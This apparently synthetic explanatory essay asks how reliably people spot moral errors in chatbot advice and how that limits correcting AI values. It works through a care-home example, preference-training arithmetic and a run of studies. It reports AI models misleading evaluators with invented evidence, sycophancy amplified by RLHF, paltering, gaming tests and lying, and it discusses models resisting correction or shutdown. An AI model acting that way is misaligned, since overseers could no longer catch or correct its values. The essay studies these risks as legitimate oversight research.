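# How well people recognize moral errors in AI outputs, and what this means for correcting AI values

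## How human moral judgment enters the correction of AI values

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, routinely give moral advice. Developers train them towards particular values, but the training does not always produce the intended ones. Correction then usually depends on a person reading an output and recognizing a moral error, either in the verdict (the answer's overall judgment) or in the reasons given for it. Here, "reviewer" means anyone whose judgment of an output can lead to a correction, including paid raters, expert testers, official overseers and users who complain. Human oversight can steer the values of AI systems if reviewers recognize moral errors reliably, but otherwise much of that oversight has little effect.

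Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether to move her father into a care home. He is 81, increasingly confused, and lives with her. She gets this reply:

> You have cared for your father for two years, and it isn't selfish to admit that you are near your limit. He has left the stove on twice this month, and a good home has staff awake at night, which no family can promise. Your health matters too, and so do your children, who see less of you than they should. Moving him would be an act of care rather than a failure, and he may get more from a daughter who visits rested than from one who is always exhausted.

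The reply is kind and specific, and most of its points are relevant, but it doesn't consider what the father wants. He may have told her years ago where he hoped to grow old, and on a good morning he may still be able to tell her. This is an omission, a fault in which an answer leaves out a consideration or a person it needed to include. The recommendation might still be right. What it would take to correct the fault depends on how the model came to answer this way.

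### Where a language model gets its values

A developer begins with pretraining, in which the network learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. It picks up grammar, facts and how people argue about right and wrong. Human judgment enters at this stage mainly through the choice of text, since there are no answers yet to review. Joe Carlsmith (2026), a philosopher at the AI company Anthropic, argued in a talk at Yale Law School that current models already understand moral common sense. If so, the care-home answer does not come from ignorance. If asked directly whether an old man's wishes matter, the same model will very probably say yes. The problem is what it raises unprompted, which later training shapes.

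The developer next gives the model sample answers to imitate. This is the first stage where a person must notice moral errors, because anyone who writes or approves a sample that leaves out the father is directly training the model to leave him out.

Then comes preference training, which pushes the model towards the outputs that reviewers prefer. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, set out the standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. From many such choices the developer fits a reward model, a second network that takes a text and returns a single number, its score. In the usual version, the predicted chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

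1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))),

where r(A) and r(B) are the two scores. Equal scores mean a prediction of 50 per cent, and a lead of one point means about 73 per cent. The developer fits the scores so that these predictions match the raters' actual choices as closely as possible, and then adjusts the language model to produce answers that score well. The reward model can grade millions of answers that no person will ever read.

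So the rater is the next person who has to notice that the care-home answer leaves out what the father has said about moving. If she is also shown a clumsier answer that begins by asking about this, she can choose it, but she will probably choose the warm one unless she sees the omission. Either way, she passes on only her choice, not her reason for it. Other raters may also outnumber her, and according to Ghafouri and colleagues, developers train reward models to predict the majority's choice and tend to drop or discount the items on which raters disagree.

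Their larger complaint is that the procedure assumes raters have a settled preference to report. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions on which they have no real opinion, and that small changes in wording affect the answers. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent raters from two datasets of human ratings, the majority's classification of prompts as harmful or not flipped for 18.6 per cent of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. This is good evidence that the training signal depends heavily on who does the rating, but weaker evidence about moral errors, because a rater who overlooks absent relatives every time is perfectly consistent. The paper makes a similar point when it notes that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, and that no test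 of consistency will detect the difference. A rater with the second reading would prefer the care-home answer every time.

Developers also hand part of the rating to AI systems, which work from written principles. TDWI (2026), an education and research organization for data professionals, describes one such method, constitutional AI. The model drafts an answer, criticizes it against the principles and revises it, and the revised answers become training data. A model then compares pairs of answers using the same principles, and its choices train the reward model. Anthropic, which develops Claude, reports that Claude now produces a lot of this kind of material, including rankings of possible responses.

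With AI raters, the people who must notice errors are the people who write the principles and whoever checks the rankings. Anthropic's principles distinguish the people Claude works for from third parties whose interests it should also weigh, and the father is plainly a third party. Someone still has to check whether an AI judge applies that distinction to a soothing paragraph about respite, usually by comparing its judgments with human opinion. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) defines bias in an AI judge as any departure of its preferences from human ones, so sharing a human blind spot would not count as bias.

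The public has some say over the principles too. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people about how its models should behave, compared their views with its written principles, the Model Spec, and made changes where the two disagreed. Participants in such a survey can object to a bad principle, but they are less able to detect when a model fails to follow a good one.

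Human judgment also enters through testing, the last place it can. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a set of test scenarios meant to cover as many of the Model Spec's assertions as possible with a few examples. Test designers have to foresee a fault to test for it. If they write a scenario about elder care and grade the answers for warmth and safety, the care-home reply passes. After release, it is up to users to notice faults, and OpenAI concedes that some situations appear only at that scale and that no training can cover them all. In the care-home example, the user is a tired woman who has just read that she is doing the right thing. Her father would spot the gap at once, but he never sees the conversation.

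### The correction channel

*Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 172 papers and concluded that alignment is a continuing process between people and machines that has to cope with the cognitive limits of both. We can call the human side of that process the correction channel. It has four steps, which lead from a person noticing a moral error to a change in how the system behaves.

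1. Someone notices that something is wrong with the answer.
2. She works out what is wrong. "It felt a bit glib" may lead a developer to adjust the tone, while "it never asks what he wants" points to the omission.
3. She reports it, through a rating, a test result or a complaint.
4. The developer changes the training, or changes the deployment by rewriting the standing instructions, blocking some outputs or withdrawing the model.

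Amanda Askell, who leads the work on Claude's principles, told Lawfare that outsiders who see a model behave badly cannot always tell whether its makers intended the behavior or made a mistake in training. Published principles help because users can at least report behavior that departs from them. When training accidentally pushes a model's behavior away from the Model Spec, OpenAI treats this as a serious bug and adjusts either the model or the document.

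Training can fail to correct a model's values even after people have reported the problem clearly and accurately. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained eleven copies of a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, on survey answers that leaned by varying amounts towards the majority opinions of Democrats or Republicans. They then tried to bring each copy back to equal agreement with both. Training the copies further to imitate sample answers worked for all eleven, using mixtures in which between 40 and 60 per cent of the answers favoured one side. Direct preference optimization, which learns directly from pairs of chosen and rejected answers without a separate reward model, was less effective. Balanced data left the copies close to where they had started, and the most slanted copies needed a clear majority of opposing opinions. Some training sequences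 that included a reinforcement-learning stage could not restore balance in certain copies with any mixture. Political opinions are not moral errors, and the leading models are far larger, so the percentages will not carry over, but the experiment does show that developers can decide to remove a value and still fail to remove it.

Unlike a failure at step one, a failure at step four still leaves traces, such as an unresolved complaint, a test that the next version fails again, or a user who is angry about being ignored. When the woman misses the error, she thanks the chatbot and closes the window, and the log looks the same as the log of a sound answer. When a rater misses an error, the rating looks like an ordinary preference and may even reward the flawed answer. Counting complaints therefore cannot show how many errors people miss, so researchers plant errors on purpose to know where they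 are.

People often notice other kinds of mistakes without looking for them, as when a faulty program crashes or accounts with an arithmetic error don't balance. The father's family might also notice that he is unhappy in the home, but they would have many other explanations for it, and few people would trace it back to a paragraph an AI wrote months before.

### Faults in the verdict and faults in the reasons

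An AI's answer to a moral question can reach the wrong conclusion. Suppose it advises a family to move their father out of his home, although he has told everyone he wants to stay and the family can afford a night carer who would keep him safe. That advice is bad, and a reviewer who knows the facts can object to it without studying the argument.

An AI can also give bad reasons for a right verdict. Perhaps no carer is available and the father agrees to go when his daughter finally asks him. Moving him is right, but the AI reached that verdict by weighing his safety and his family's needs, without considering his wishes. A reviewer who checks only the recommendation will pass it. The flaw matters because the AI will apply the same reasoning to other families, including some where the parent is lucid and refuses. OpenAI describes the general problem that a model can give the right outputs in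 training for unintended reasons, and then behave in unintended ways when the situation changes.

Finally, the stated reasons may have played no part in producing the verdict. The model might have recommended the move because the woman's wording showed what she hoped to hear, and mentioned the stove and the night staff only to justify it. Careful reading won't expose this, since the stated reasons could still be excellent. A reviewer would have to vary the question, for instance by removing the stove or reversing the daughter's apparent wishes, and see whether the verdict changes. Asking the model for its real reasons is not a reliable substitute for this test. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out Anthropic's principles, acknowledges that Claude may be unsure whether its reports about itself match what is happening inside it.

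Skill at spotting AI prose is little evidence of skill at spotting moral errors. The woman knows she is talking to a chatbot and still misses the omission. Another reader might take the paragraph for a letter from an aunt and see immediately that the aunt forgot to ask the old man. A reader who distrusts everything a machine writes will also reject sound answers along with flawed ones.

### Why developers want people to be able to correct a model

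Askell and colleagues at Anthropic write that training is still far from perfect, so any given version of Claude could have harmful values or mistaken views, possibly without being aware of it. They therefore ask Claude not to undermine legitimate human efforts to oversee, correct or shut it down, and to rank this above its other ethical commitments for now. Claude may still object and may refuse to take part in something it finds abhorrent, but it may not use lies or sabotage to escape correction.

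Askell and colleagues compare four possibilities. If a model has good values and accepts correction, people lose very little, because they will seldom need to overrule it. If it has bad values and accepts correction, people can avert the harm. A model with good values that resists correction may turn out fine, but only by luck, and one with bad values that resists could be catastrophic. Since nobody can yet verify which kind of values a model has, a model that accepts correction is the safer choice. The researchers acknowledge that they may end up restricting a trustworthy model in ways they would regret if they could see its values clearly.

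A model's willingness to accept correction protects against bad values only if somebody notices that the values are bad. Askell and colleagues mean this protection to cover values that are "subtly or egregiously bad", but subtly bad values are much harder to recognize. If a model recommended abandoning confused parents, it would cause an outcry within days. If it only tended to overlook the parents' interests when the person asking was exhausted and sympathetic, it could go on doing so for years while accepting every correction anyone proposed.

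Oversight rules also depend on human moral judgment. Crafa and Scantamburlo (2025) note in *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems* that the European Union's AI Act requires overseers to have the necessary skills, training and authority, and that earlier research found that having a human present is not enough. Some overseers rely too heavily on automated outputs, and others distrust them too much. Crafa and Scantamburlo argue that most work on oversight treats it as a procedure to follow, although much of the task is moral judgment.

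### Three positions on what people can recognize

One view is that people catch the serious moral errors in AI outputs, and that the errors they miss are mostly small. The reasoning is that most adults have practiced moral judgment since childhood, and a popular chatbot has a vast number of readers, any of whom can report a problem. If this view is right, reviewers given a mix of sound and flawed answers will flag the serious faults and leave the sound answers alone.

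The opposing view is that people miss the errors that matter most. Crude errors are easy to see and soon fixed, so those that remain are omissions, errors obscured by fluent prose, and errors in conclusions the reader already favored. If this is right, people should get worse at recognizing errors as answers become better written and more agreeable, and adding more readers will not help much, because many of them will overlook the same errors.

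Others hold that the question has no answer, because moral truth is contested and there is no agreed standard for grading reviewers. Developers accept part of this. OpenAI writes that its models often work in areas where no single moral answer has everyone's agreement, and Askell and colleagues leave open whether a universal ethics exists. The objection is strong against scoring verdicts on abortion or euthanasia, but much weaker against scoring the care-home answer. People who disagree about whether the father should move, and about what makes any moral claim true, can still agree that someone should have asked him.

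## What training does with the errors reviewers miss

If one rater overlooks the father's wishes in the care-home answer, the mistake barely affects the result, because a developer collects many thousands of choices. But if most raters overlook the same thing, preference training rewards the omission and makes it more common. The argument for this uses the reward formula from the previous section.

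### When the flawed answer gets the higher reward

That formula, known as the Bradley-Terry model, also runs in the other direction, from votes to scores. If a share p of raters prefer answer A to answer B, the scores that fit their choices best satisfy

r(A) − r(B) = ln(p / (1 − p)).

The right-hand side is the log-odds that a rater prefers A. A three-to-one majority, for example, gives a gap of about 1.1.

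Suppose raters compare the warm care-home answer with a plainer one that begins by asking what the father wants. A share d of them notice the omission in the warm answer and choose the plain one. The others don't notice, and choose the warm answer with probability e, which stands for how much more eloquent it is. The warm answer then gets (1 − d) × e of the votes, and it gets the higher reward whenever that product exceeds one half. Put the other way round, the sound answer wins only if

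d > 1 − 1/(2e).

More than about 29 per cent of raters must notice the flaw if e = 0.7, and more than about 44 per cent if e = 0.9.

| Share who notice the flaw | Votes for the flawed answer, e = 0.7 | Its reward lead | Votes for the flawed answer, e = 0.9 | Its reward lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 63% | +0.53 | 81% | +1.45 |
| 30% | 49% | −0.04 | 63% | +0.53 |
| 50% | 35% | −0.62 | 45% | −0.20 |

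If 30 per cent of a panel spot the omission, the sound answer narrowly beats a flawed answer that is somewhat better written, but loses clearly to one that is much better written. If the flawed answer has no advantage in style (e = 0.5 or less), the sound answer gets at least half the votes even when hardly anyone notices the omission.

This model is simplified. Some raters will notice the omission and choose the warm answer anyway, which raises the share who must notice. The model also assumes that every answer has a single underlying quality on which raters agree apart from noise. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey of the theory behind reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), lists ways real preferences break this assumption, such as people preferring A to B, B to C and then C to A, or different raters wanting different things. When raters differ, a developer cannot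 tell from choices between pairs what kinds of rater are in the pool. In the 63-to-37 case with e = 0.9, 30 of the 37 who chose the plain answer had seen the omission and 7 just liked plain prose, but a developer with only the votes cannot tell the two groups apart.

Developers also rarely collect hundreds of votes on one pair of responses. They fit the reward model to many pairs, so it matches the votes on each pair only roughly. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves that a bias in the raters' choices still carries over into the reward if the bias is large enough compared with the fitting error.

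### Random mistakes and shared mistakes

Collecting more labels is a good remedy for some kinds of human error. Suppose every rater can see the omission, but 40 per cent of the time they are bored and click at random. The sound answer gets 60 per cent of the votes from attentive clicks and another 20 per cent from lucky ones, so it wins with 80 per cent. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) describes inattention similarly, with annotators who either judge properly or pick at random. Such raters weaken the signal but cannot reverse it. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), random noise flipped 33.6 per cent of 300,000 simulated labels. The trend found with clean labels persisted, though the fit was slightly looser, probably because the noise needs more samples to average out.

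Collecting more votes does not correct a mistake that most raters share. Suppose 63 per cent of raters choose the flawed answer because most of them miss the same omission. With 100 votes, the margin of error is about 9 points either way, so the developer might see anything from 54 to 72 per cent. With 10,000 votes, the margin is about 1 point, so the developer gets a more precise estimate of the same preference for the wrong answer.

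Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, work through a version of this for raters under strain. If a fifth of the labels come from people whose working conditions make them 15 points more likely to choose one kind of answer, the overall vote moves by 3 points. An even split becomes 53 to 47, and the reward gap becomes about 0.12. This can happen without the raters influencing one another. If they also tend to err together, because they work for the same vendor under the same conditions, the bias stays the same size but becomes harder to measure. For example, 1,000 raters in clusters of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each cluster, provide only as much information as 48 independent raters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect that distressed raters come to favor unconditional reassurance, but they have not measured this, and their numbers are illustrations.

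The same arithmetic applies to a moral blind spot, and the care-home case shows an obvious way one could arise. Even if the raters work independently, they all read the same message from the exhausted daughter and never hear from her father.

### Why the errors that remain are hard to see

When the developer trains the language model to score well, a penalty keeps it from drifting too far from where it started. In the ideal case, the odds of one answer against another change by a factor of

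exp(reward gap / λ),

where λ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the model began by giving the warm and the plain care-home answers equally often, and raters split 63 to 37. With λ = 1, the trained model reproduces the raters' split. With λ = 0.1, it gives the warm answer about 200 times as often as the plain one. The 37 per cent who preferred the plain answer have almost no effect on what users see.

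Training also changes which errors are left. Imagine 100 flawed answers, half with a crude error that reviewers catch 90 per cent of the time and half with a subtle one that they catch 20 per cent of the time. If training removes whatever reviewers catch, 5 crude errors and 40 subtle ones survive. The same reviewers, who caught 55 per cent of the original errors, would catch only about 28 per cent of the remaining ones. A developer who counts flagged errors would see a fall of 77 per cent, although errors had fallen by only 55 per cent. This example is optimistic because it assumes that training only removes answers. In practice the model also produces more of whatever scores well, including eloquent answers whose faults nobody noticed.

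In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider AI systems that do safety research. They expect that training these systems on human approval will concentrate errors among those that reviewers are least likely to catch, even if the systems have no hidden aims. Their concern is with tasks that lack clear criteria and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. Moral advice often lacks clear criteria, but only studies of people can show whether their judgment of it is systematically flawed.

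A low average error rate among reviewers offers limited protection. Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute points out in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* that people may be right about nearly all the questions they ordinarily meet, but trained systems can steer them towards the few kinds they get wrong. He is writing about AI systems that debate in front of a human judge, where more sampling deals with random error but systematic error requires asking different questions. For the care-home answer, reviewers might be asked "Whose life does this decision change, and did the answer ask about their wishes?" instead of "Which answer is better?"

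Shapira and colleagues tested whether optimization follows the reward gap, using factual questions in which the user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged a correct one. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of questions. The researchers then had a model draft several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of drafts grew, the kept reply agreed with the mistake more often on questions where agreement had scored higher and less often on the rest, as the theory predicts.

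### Experiments on approval and accuracy

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on this subject. The researchers trained small language models to win approval, then asked people to judge answers from before and after the training. In the reading task, 35 evaluators had three minutes to choose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (word fragments). They also saw the model's argument for one of the answers, which could help or mislead them. In the programming task, 10 students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run their own tests. The evaluators did not know which version of the model they were judging.

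After training, approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while accuracy hardly changed. On questions that both versions got wrong, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41 to 65 per cent with a reward model built for the reading task, from 47 to 70 per cent with one built from public votes on chatbot answers, and from 30 to 48 per cent in programming. Evaluators spent at least as long on the later answers, so they had not become lazier. On the reading task, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and argued consistently for one answer, whereas the earlier version sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other.

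Many people took this as evidence that ordinary preference training teaches models to mislead people. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, give good reasons to doubt that. They found that the code for the reading task cut the passages so short during training that the model could not have worked out the right answer in about 86 to 88 per cent of cases. The reward model never saw the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check whether it was right. Wen and colleagues replied that evaluators in real life also work with limited information.

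Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the full passages, a newer model and some other changes. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, whereas in the original study it had fallen as the reward rose. When they kept the newer language model but cut the passages short again and hid them from the reward model, accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall as the reward rose. So training on a reward that does not depend on the truth does not always reproduce the original result. They repeated only one of the three set-ups and did not redo the human study. They accept that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

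The evidence supports a narrower claim than the original title suggests. The evaluators had the passages in front of them and still accepted more wrong answers from the trained model. The experiment is poor evidence of how often standard training produces such a model, but the two studies fit the theory fairly well. In one, a model rewarded by a judge who could not see the truth became more persuasive but not more accurate. In the other, the judge could see the truth, and the model became more accurate.

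*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a related pattern with a different measure. After preference training, more than 80 per cent of a model's answers got the highest satisfaction rating, a 48 per cent increase. In a marketplace scenario, the training also increased empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements. The care-home answer most resembles paltering, since nothing the chatbot wrote is false. But the result concerns the model's language and doesn't show whether careful readers would have caught the problem.

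None of these experiments involved people judging moral reasoning. They make the mechanism plausible, but we need other evidence to estimate d for moral errors.

### Whether judging is easier than producing

Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, argued in his 2022 essay *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* that judging work is generally easier than doing it, and made this a central reason for his optimism. Spectators can follow a match they could never play in, and buyers can compare phones they could never build. A paper for a leading machine-learning conference might take over 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours for a committee to review, yet separate committees agree on 77 per cent of decisions. If the same holds for AI outputs, people can supervise work that they could not do themselves.

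Leike also gives exceptions, such as food supplements. Shoppers can't tell whether a supplement works, so poor products flood the market where regulation is weak. He warns that evaluation may be much harder when someone has designed the output to deceive, or when the evaluator can't try it out. He is more confident overall in a later essay, *Alignment is not solved*, though he also notes that early models trained heavily with reinforcement learning gamed software tests and lied.

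Moral advice is more like the supplement than the phone, because the rater never finds out how the father fared. Agreement among reviewers is also weak evidence that an answer is good, since people who share a blind spot will agree. To notice that an answer omits the father's wishes, a rater has to think of them herself, which is a large part of writing a good answer. Comparing two answers helps if one of them mentions the missing point, but not if both leave it out.

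Even if judging an answer is easier than producing one, too few raters may notice a flaw to meet the threshold. If only 10 per cent of raters could write a sound answer and 40 per cent could recognize the flaw in a bad one, the sound answer would still lose when e = 0.9. The share who notice can also fall over time. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, warn that tired overseers approve fluent explanations quickly, and that training on those approvals would favor outputs that are easy to skim.

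### Whether models generalize from clear cases

Reviewers may not need to catch every subtle error. If a model learns from obvious cases to account for what an affected person wants, it may do so in harder cases too. In his talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike describes generalizing from well-supervised tasks as one of two broad strategies for overseeing capable systems. He says the most extreme version of this strategy is to collect a lot of feedback and "hope for the best".

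Suppose half of the comparisons involve a blatant omission, and raters prefer the sound answer 95 to 5. The other half involve a subtle omission, and raters prefer the flawed answer 63 to 37. Flawed answers then get 34 per cent of the combined vote. A reward model that treats all omissions alike fits this combined vote, so it scores the sound answer higher in every comparison, including those where most raters chose wrongly. A reward model that distinguishes the two kinds penalizes blatant omissions and rewards subtle ones. The votes are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from whether the reward model separates the two kinds of omission.

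Near-unanimous rejections of flawed answers help disproportionately. Shapira and colleagues show that under light optimization, whether a type of answer becomes more common depends on its average log-odds of winning a comparison, and log-odds grow steeply as a vote approaches unanimity. One comparison that a flawed type loses 99 to 1 outweighs twenty that it wins 55 to 45. But under heavier optimization, the highest-scoring answers matter increasingly, and these may include flawed ones that almost nobody noticed.

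This reply therefore depends on people recognizing the clear cases reliably and on the model learning the reason behind their choices. It works best if developers leave out the comparisons that reviewers tend to get wrong, since those teach the opposite lesson, but developers must first know which comparisons those are. Bowkis and colleagues raise the similar difficulty that nobody can directly measure whether good behavior has carried over to a hard task without some way to judge performance on that task.

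### Whether written principles solve the problem

A developer can also write down what a good answer must do and have an AI judge apply it. Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for supervision by explicit rules or by models, because it may avoid biases in human ratings. Written principles can also correct errors that most raters miss. If only 5 per cent of raters notice that answers neglect absent relatives, the other 95 per cent outvote them. But an AI judge can apply a principle written by one of those 5 per cent to millions of answers. It is then enough for one person with influence over the principles to recognize the error, however few raters notice it.

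But someone must recognize a kind of error before writing a rule against it, and a judge must then recognize each instance. Suppose the principle is "Consider everyone whom the decision affects." The care-home answer mentions the father's safety, his nights and the pleasure he would take in a rested daughter's visits, but not what he wants. A judge could easily pass it because it does consider him. An AI judge trained on human ratings may miss the same errors the raters missed. A model trained on its own judgments may learn to favor a certain style of moral writing regardless of its merits.

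Shapira and colleagues propose a remedy that has a similar problem. It subtracts a penalty from the reward when a model endorses a user's false belief. The mathematics is simple once a program can detect such endorsement, but detection is hard because a reply can endorse a view through framing alone. Training against an imperfect detector may also teach the model to exploit the detector's mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues propose checking approvals against independent measures of how well people are overseeing the system. When an AI judge applies written principles, the equivalent check is to give it answers with known faults and count how many it passes.

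## How to score error detection when people disagree about morality

Researchers can count the faulty answers that a human or AI judge approves only if they have an answer key showing which answers are faulty. Programmers can often get one by running the code, but there may be no key for moral answers. If people split evenly on whether the father in the care-home example should move, for instance, nobody can tell which reviewers got the verdict wrong.

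### Detection, false alarms and sensitivity

Suppose for the moment that researchers have a key. A reviewer's detection rate is the share of flawed outputs that she flags as flawed, and her false-alarm rate is the share of sound outputs that she wrongly flags. Neither number means much alone, since a reviewer who flags everything has a perfect detection rate. Psychologists combine the two in a measure of sensitivity,

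d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A reviewer with a d′ of 0 flags flawed and sound answers equally often, so her flags carry no information.

Take two invented reviewers, Ruth and Tom, who each read 100 flawed answers and 100 sound ones.

| Reviewer | Flawed answers flagged | Sound answers flagged | d′ |
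|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 80 | 10 | 0.84 − (−1.28) = 2.12 |
| Tom | 80 | 60 | 0.84 − 0.25 = 0.59 |

Ruth and Tom have the same detection rate, but Tom reaches his by flagging most of what he reads. If 5 per cent of a chatbot's real answers are flawed, about 30 per cent of Ruth's flags will be correct, compared with about 7 per cent of Tom's. A developer who acted on Tom's flags would spend nearly all the effort on answers that were fine.

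A third reviewer might flag only 50 of the flawed answers and 2 of the sound ones. Her d′ is 2.05, almost the same as Ruth's. She tells the answers apart nearly as well as Ruth does but needs to be surer before she objects. Encouraging her to object more readily would probably raise her detection rate without any training in ethics. A study that reported only detection rates would rank her well below Tom.

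### What realists, relativists and constructivists count as an error

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks. On this view, a verdict that contradicts those truths is an error, even if every reviewer on a panel, or a whole society, agrees with it. If realists are right, a complete set of correct answers exists in principle, but nobody can simply look them up.

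The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* defines metaethical relativism as the view that moral judgments are true or justified only relative to the standard of some person or group. If this view is right, researchers have to say whose standard their answer key uses. Advice to move the father could be an error for a family that puts a parent's wishes first, and sound for a family that puts the household first. The philosopher Gilbert Harman, in *What Is Moral Relativism?*, distinguishes this view from the claim that different people can be subject to different ultimate moral demands. If that claim is right too, the answer key may have to change with the person who receives the advice, no matter who grades it.

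Constructivists take a position between these two. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011), they think any moral truths there are depend on what rational agents would agree to under specified conditions of choice. An error is then a verdict those agents would reject under those conditions. Sharon Street's version ties moral truth to each agent's own practical standpoint, but agents can still be mistaken about what is true for them, as Greif notes in *A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism* (2025).

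All three camps can still count some of the same faults, including false premises and contradictions. If the chatbot tells the daughter that no family can provide care at night, when hers could easily pay for a carer, she is applying moral claims to a situation she isn't in, whatever makes those claims true. If it tells her that a lucid parent has the final say, but on the same facts tells her brother that the parent doesn't, at least one of them has bad advice by any single standard.

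The third shared fault is leaving out a consideration that the person judging would accept on reflection. If someone reminds the daughter of her father's wishes and she agrees at once that they matter, relativists and constructivists can call the omission an error by her own standards, and realists can treat her agreement as evidence of an error. The camps disagree again if she would give his wishes no weight however long she thought about them, because a realist can still call the omission an error but a relativist who judges by her standards cannot.

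### Verdicts from majorities and experts

Most researchers have used other people's verdicts as the answer key. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers that test the moral competence of language models and found that 52 compared the models' judgments with a reference standard, such as crowd-workers' labels or expert opinions. Scoring reviewers against a majority measures how well they predict what other people think.

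Online communities supply many such verdicts. On the Reddit forum Am I the Asshole?, people describe a quarrel they were in and readers say who was at fault. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) used 2,939 dilemmas from the forum to test how stable AI verdicts are, but they note that correctness is undefined in normative judgment. Readers of the forum usually get only the narrator's account, just as raters of the care-home answer get only the daughter's. People can also disagree about which verdict a reply gives, before they ask whether that verdict is right. When two people sorted 100 free-form AI replies into five verdicts about blame, they agreed on 66 per cent. They agreed on 89 per cent when the only question was whether the reply blamed the narrator at all.

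Snoswell and colleagues object that different ways of combining people's opinions give different results, and that the combined opinion may contradict itself.

| | The father understands the decision | A parent who understands the decision has the final say | So the father has the final say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reviewer 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Reviewer 3 | No | Yes | No |
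| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each reviewer is consistent, but a majority accepts each premise and a different majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. If an AI argued validly from those premises to that conclusion, its answer would count as a mistake.

Experts may draw on knowledge that crowds lack, such as how dementia affects a person's ability to decide. But moral philosophers also disagree about hard cases, usually not for lack of facts, so whoever picks the experts may also be deciding which answers count as correct.

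Snoswell and colleagues would replace the single right verdict with a range of acceptable ones. A reviewer makes a mistake if she approves a verdict outside the range, or objects to one inside it because she would have chosen differently. This leaves room for reasonable disagreement, but somebody has to decide which verdicts are acceptable. An acceptable verdict can still rest on bad reasons, so Snoswell and colleagues also want models to give adequate reasons and treat similar cases alike. Only 10 of the 69 papers checked whether verdicts were reasonable in this sense.

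### Planted faults and contradictions

Researchers can avoid grading verdicts by putting a known fault into sound reasoning, as in the experiments in the next section. For example, they might delete the sentence about what the father wants and see who misses it. This directly measures whether people notice the fault, and their responses to the unaltered version give the false-alarm rate. But the unaltered version may contain a fault that the researchers overlooked, and a reviewer who notices it would be counted as raising a false alarm. Planted faults may also be easier to spot than those that remain after training.

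Checking for contradictions requires even less agreement about the right answer. *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs* (Tennant, Henke and colleagues, 2026) compares a model whose moral verdict changes with the order of the arguments to one that claims 3 + 1 = 4 but 1 + 3 = 5. People can see that such a model has made an error without knowing the right verdict. But the test doesn't show which verdict is wrong, and a model that makes the same error in every conversation, such as neglecting absent parents, will pass it.

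Testers must also decide which changes to a case are morally irrelevant. Tennant and colleagues give the example of a parent who has promised to meet a friend for coffee, then learns that their child has had a medical emergency. The parent should now break the promise, so changing the verdict is good reasoning.

*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) centers on the distinction between moral performance, which is producing appropriate outputs, and moral competence, which is producing them because of the considerations that matter. Joshua May, a philosopher and co-author, told his university's news service that recent claims of moral expertise in AI assume a capacity that nobody yet has tests for (UAB Reporter, 2026).

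Haas and colleagues propose testing models with new questions whose answers the models cannot have memorized, and asking each question in several wordings and formats. Testers would then vary the details of a case, changing some that matter morally and some that don't. For example, a lie to one's spouse is usually fine if it protects a surprise party, but the day of the week makes no difference. Because norms differ between cultures, Haas and colleagues think the field may need a global effort to write culturally specific tests.

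The same design would work on reviewers. A reviewer who flags the care-home answer may have noticed that it leaves out the father's wishes, or she may find the tone cloying. Researchers could show her one version with a sentence added about his wishes and another with only the tone changed. If she still objects only to the second, she was probably responding to the omission.

### Rubrics that grade the reasoning

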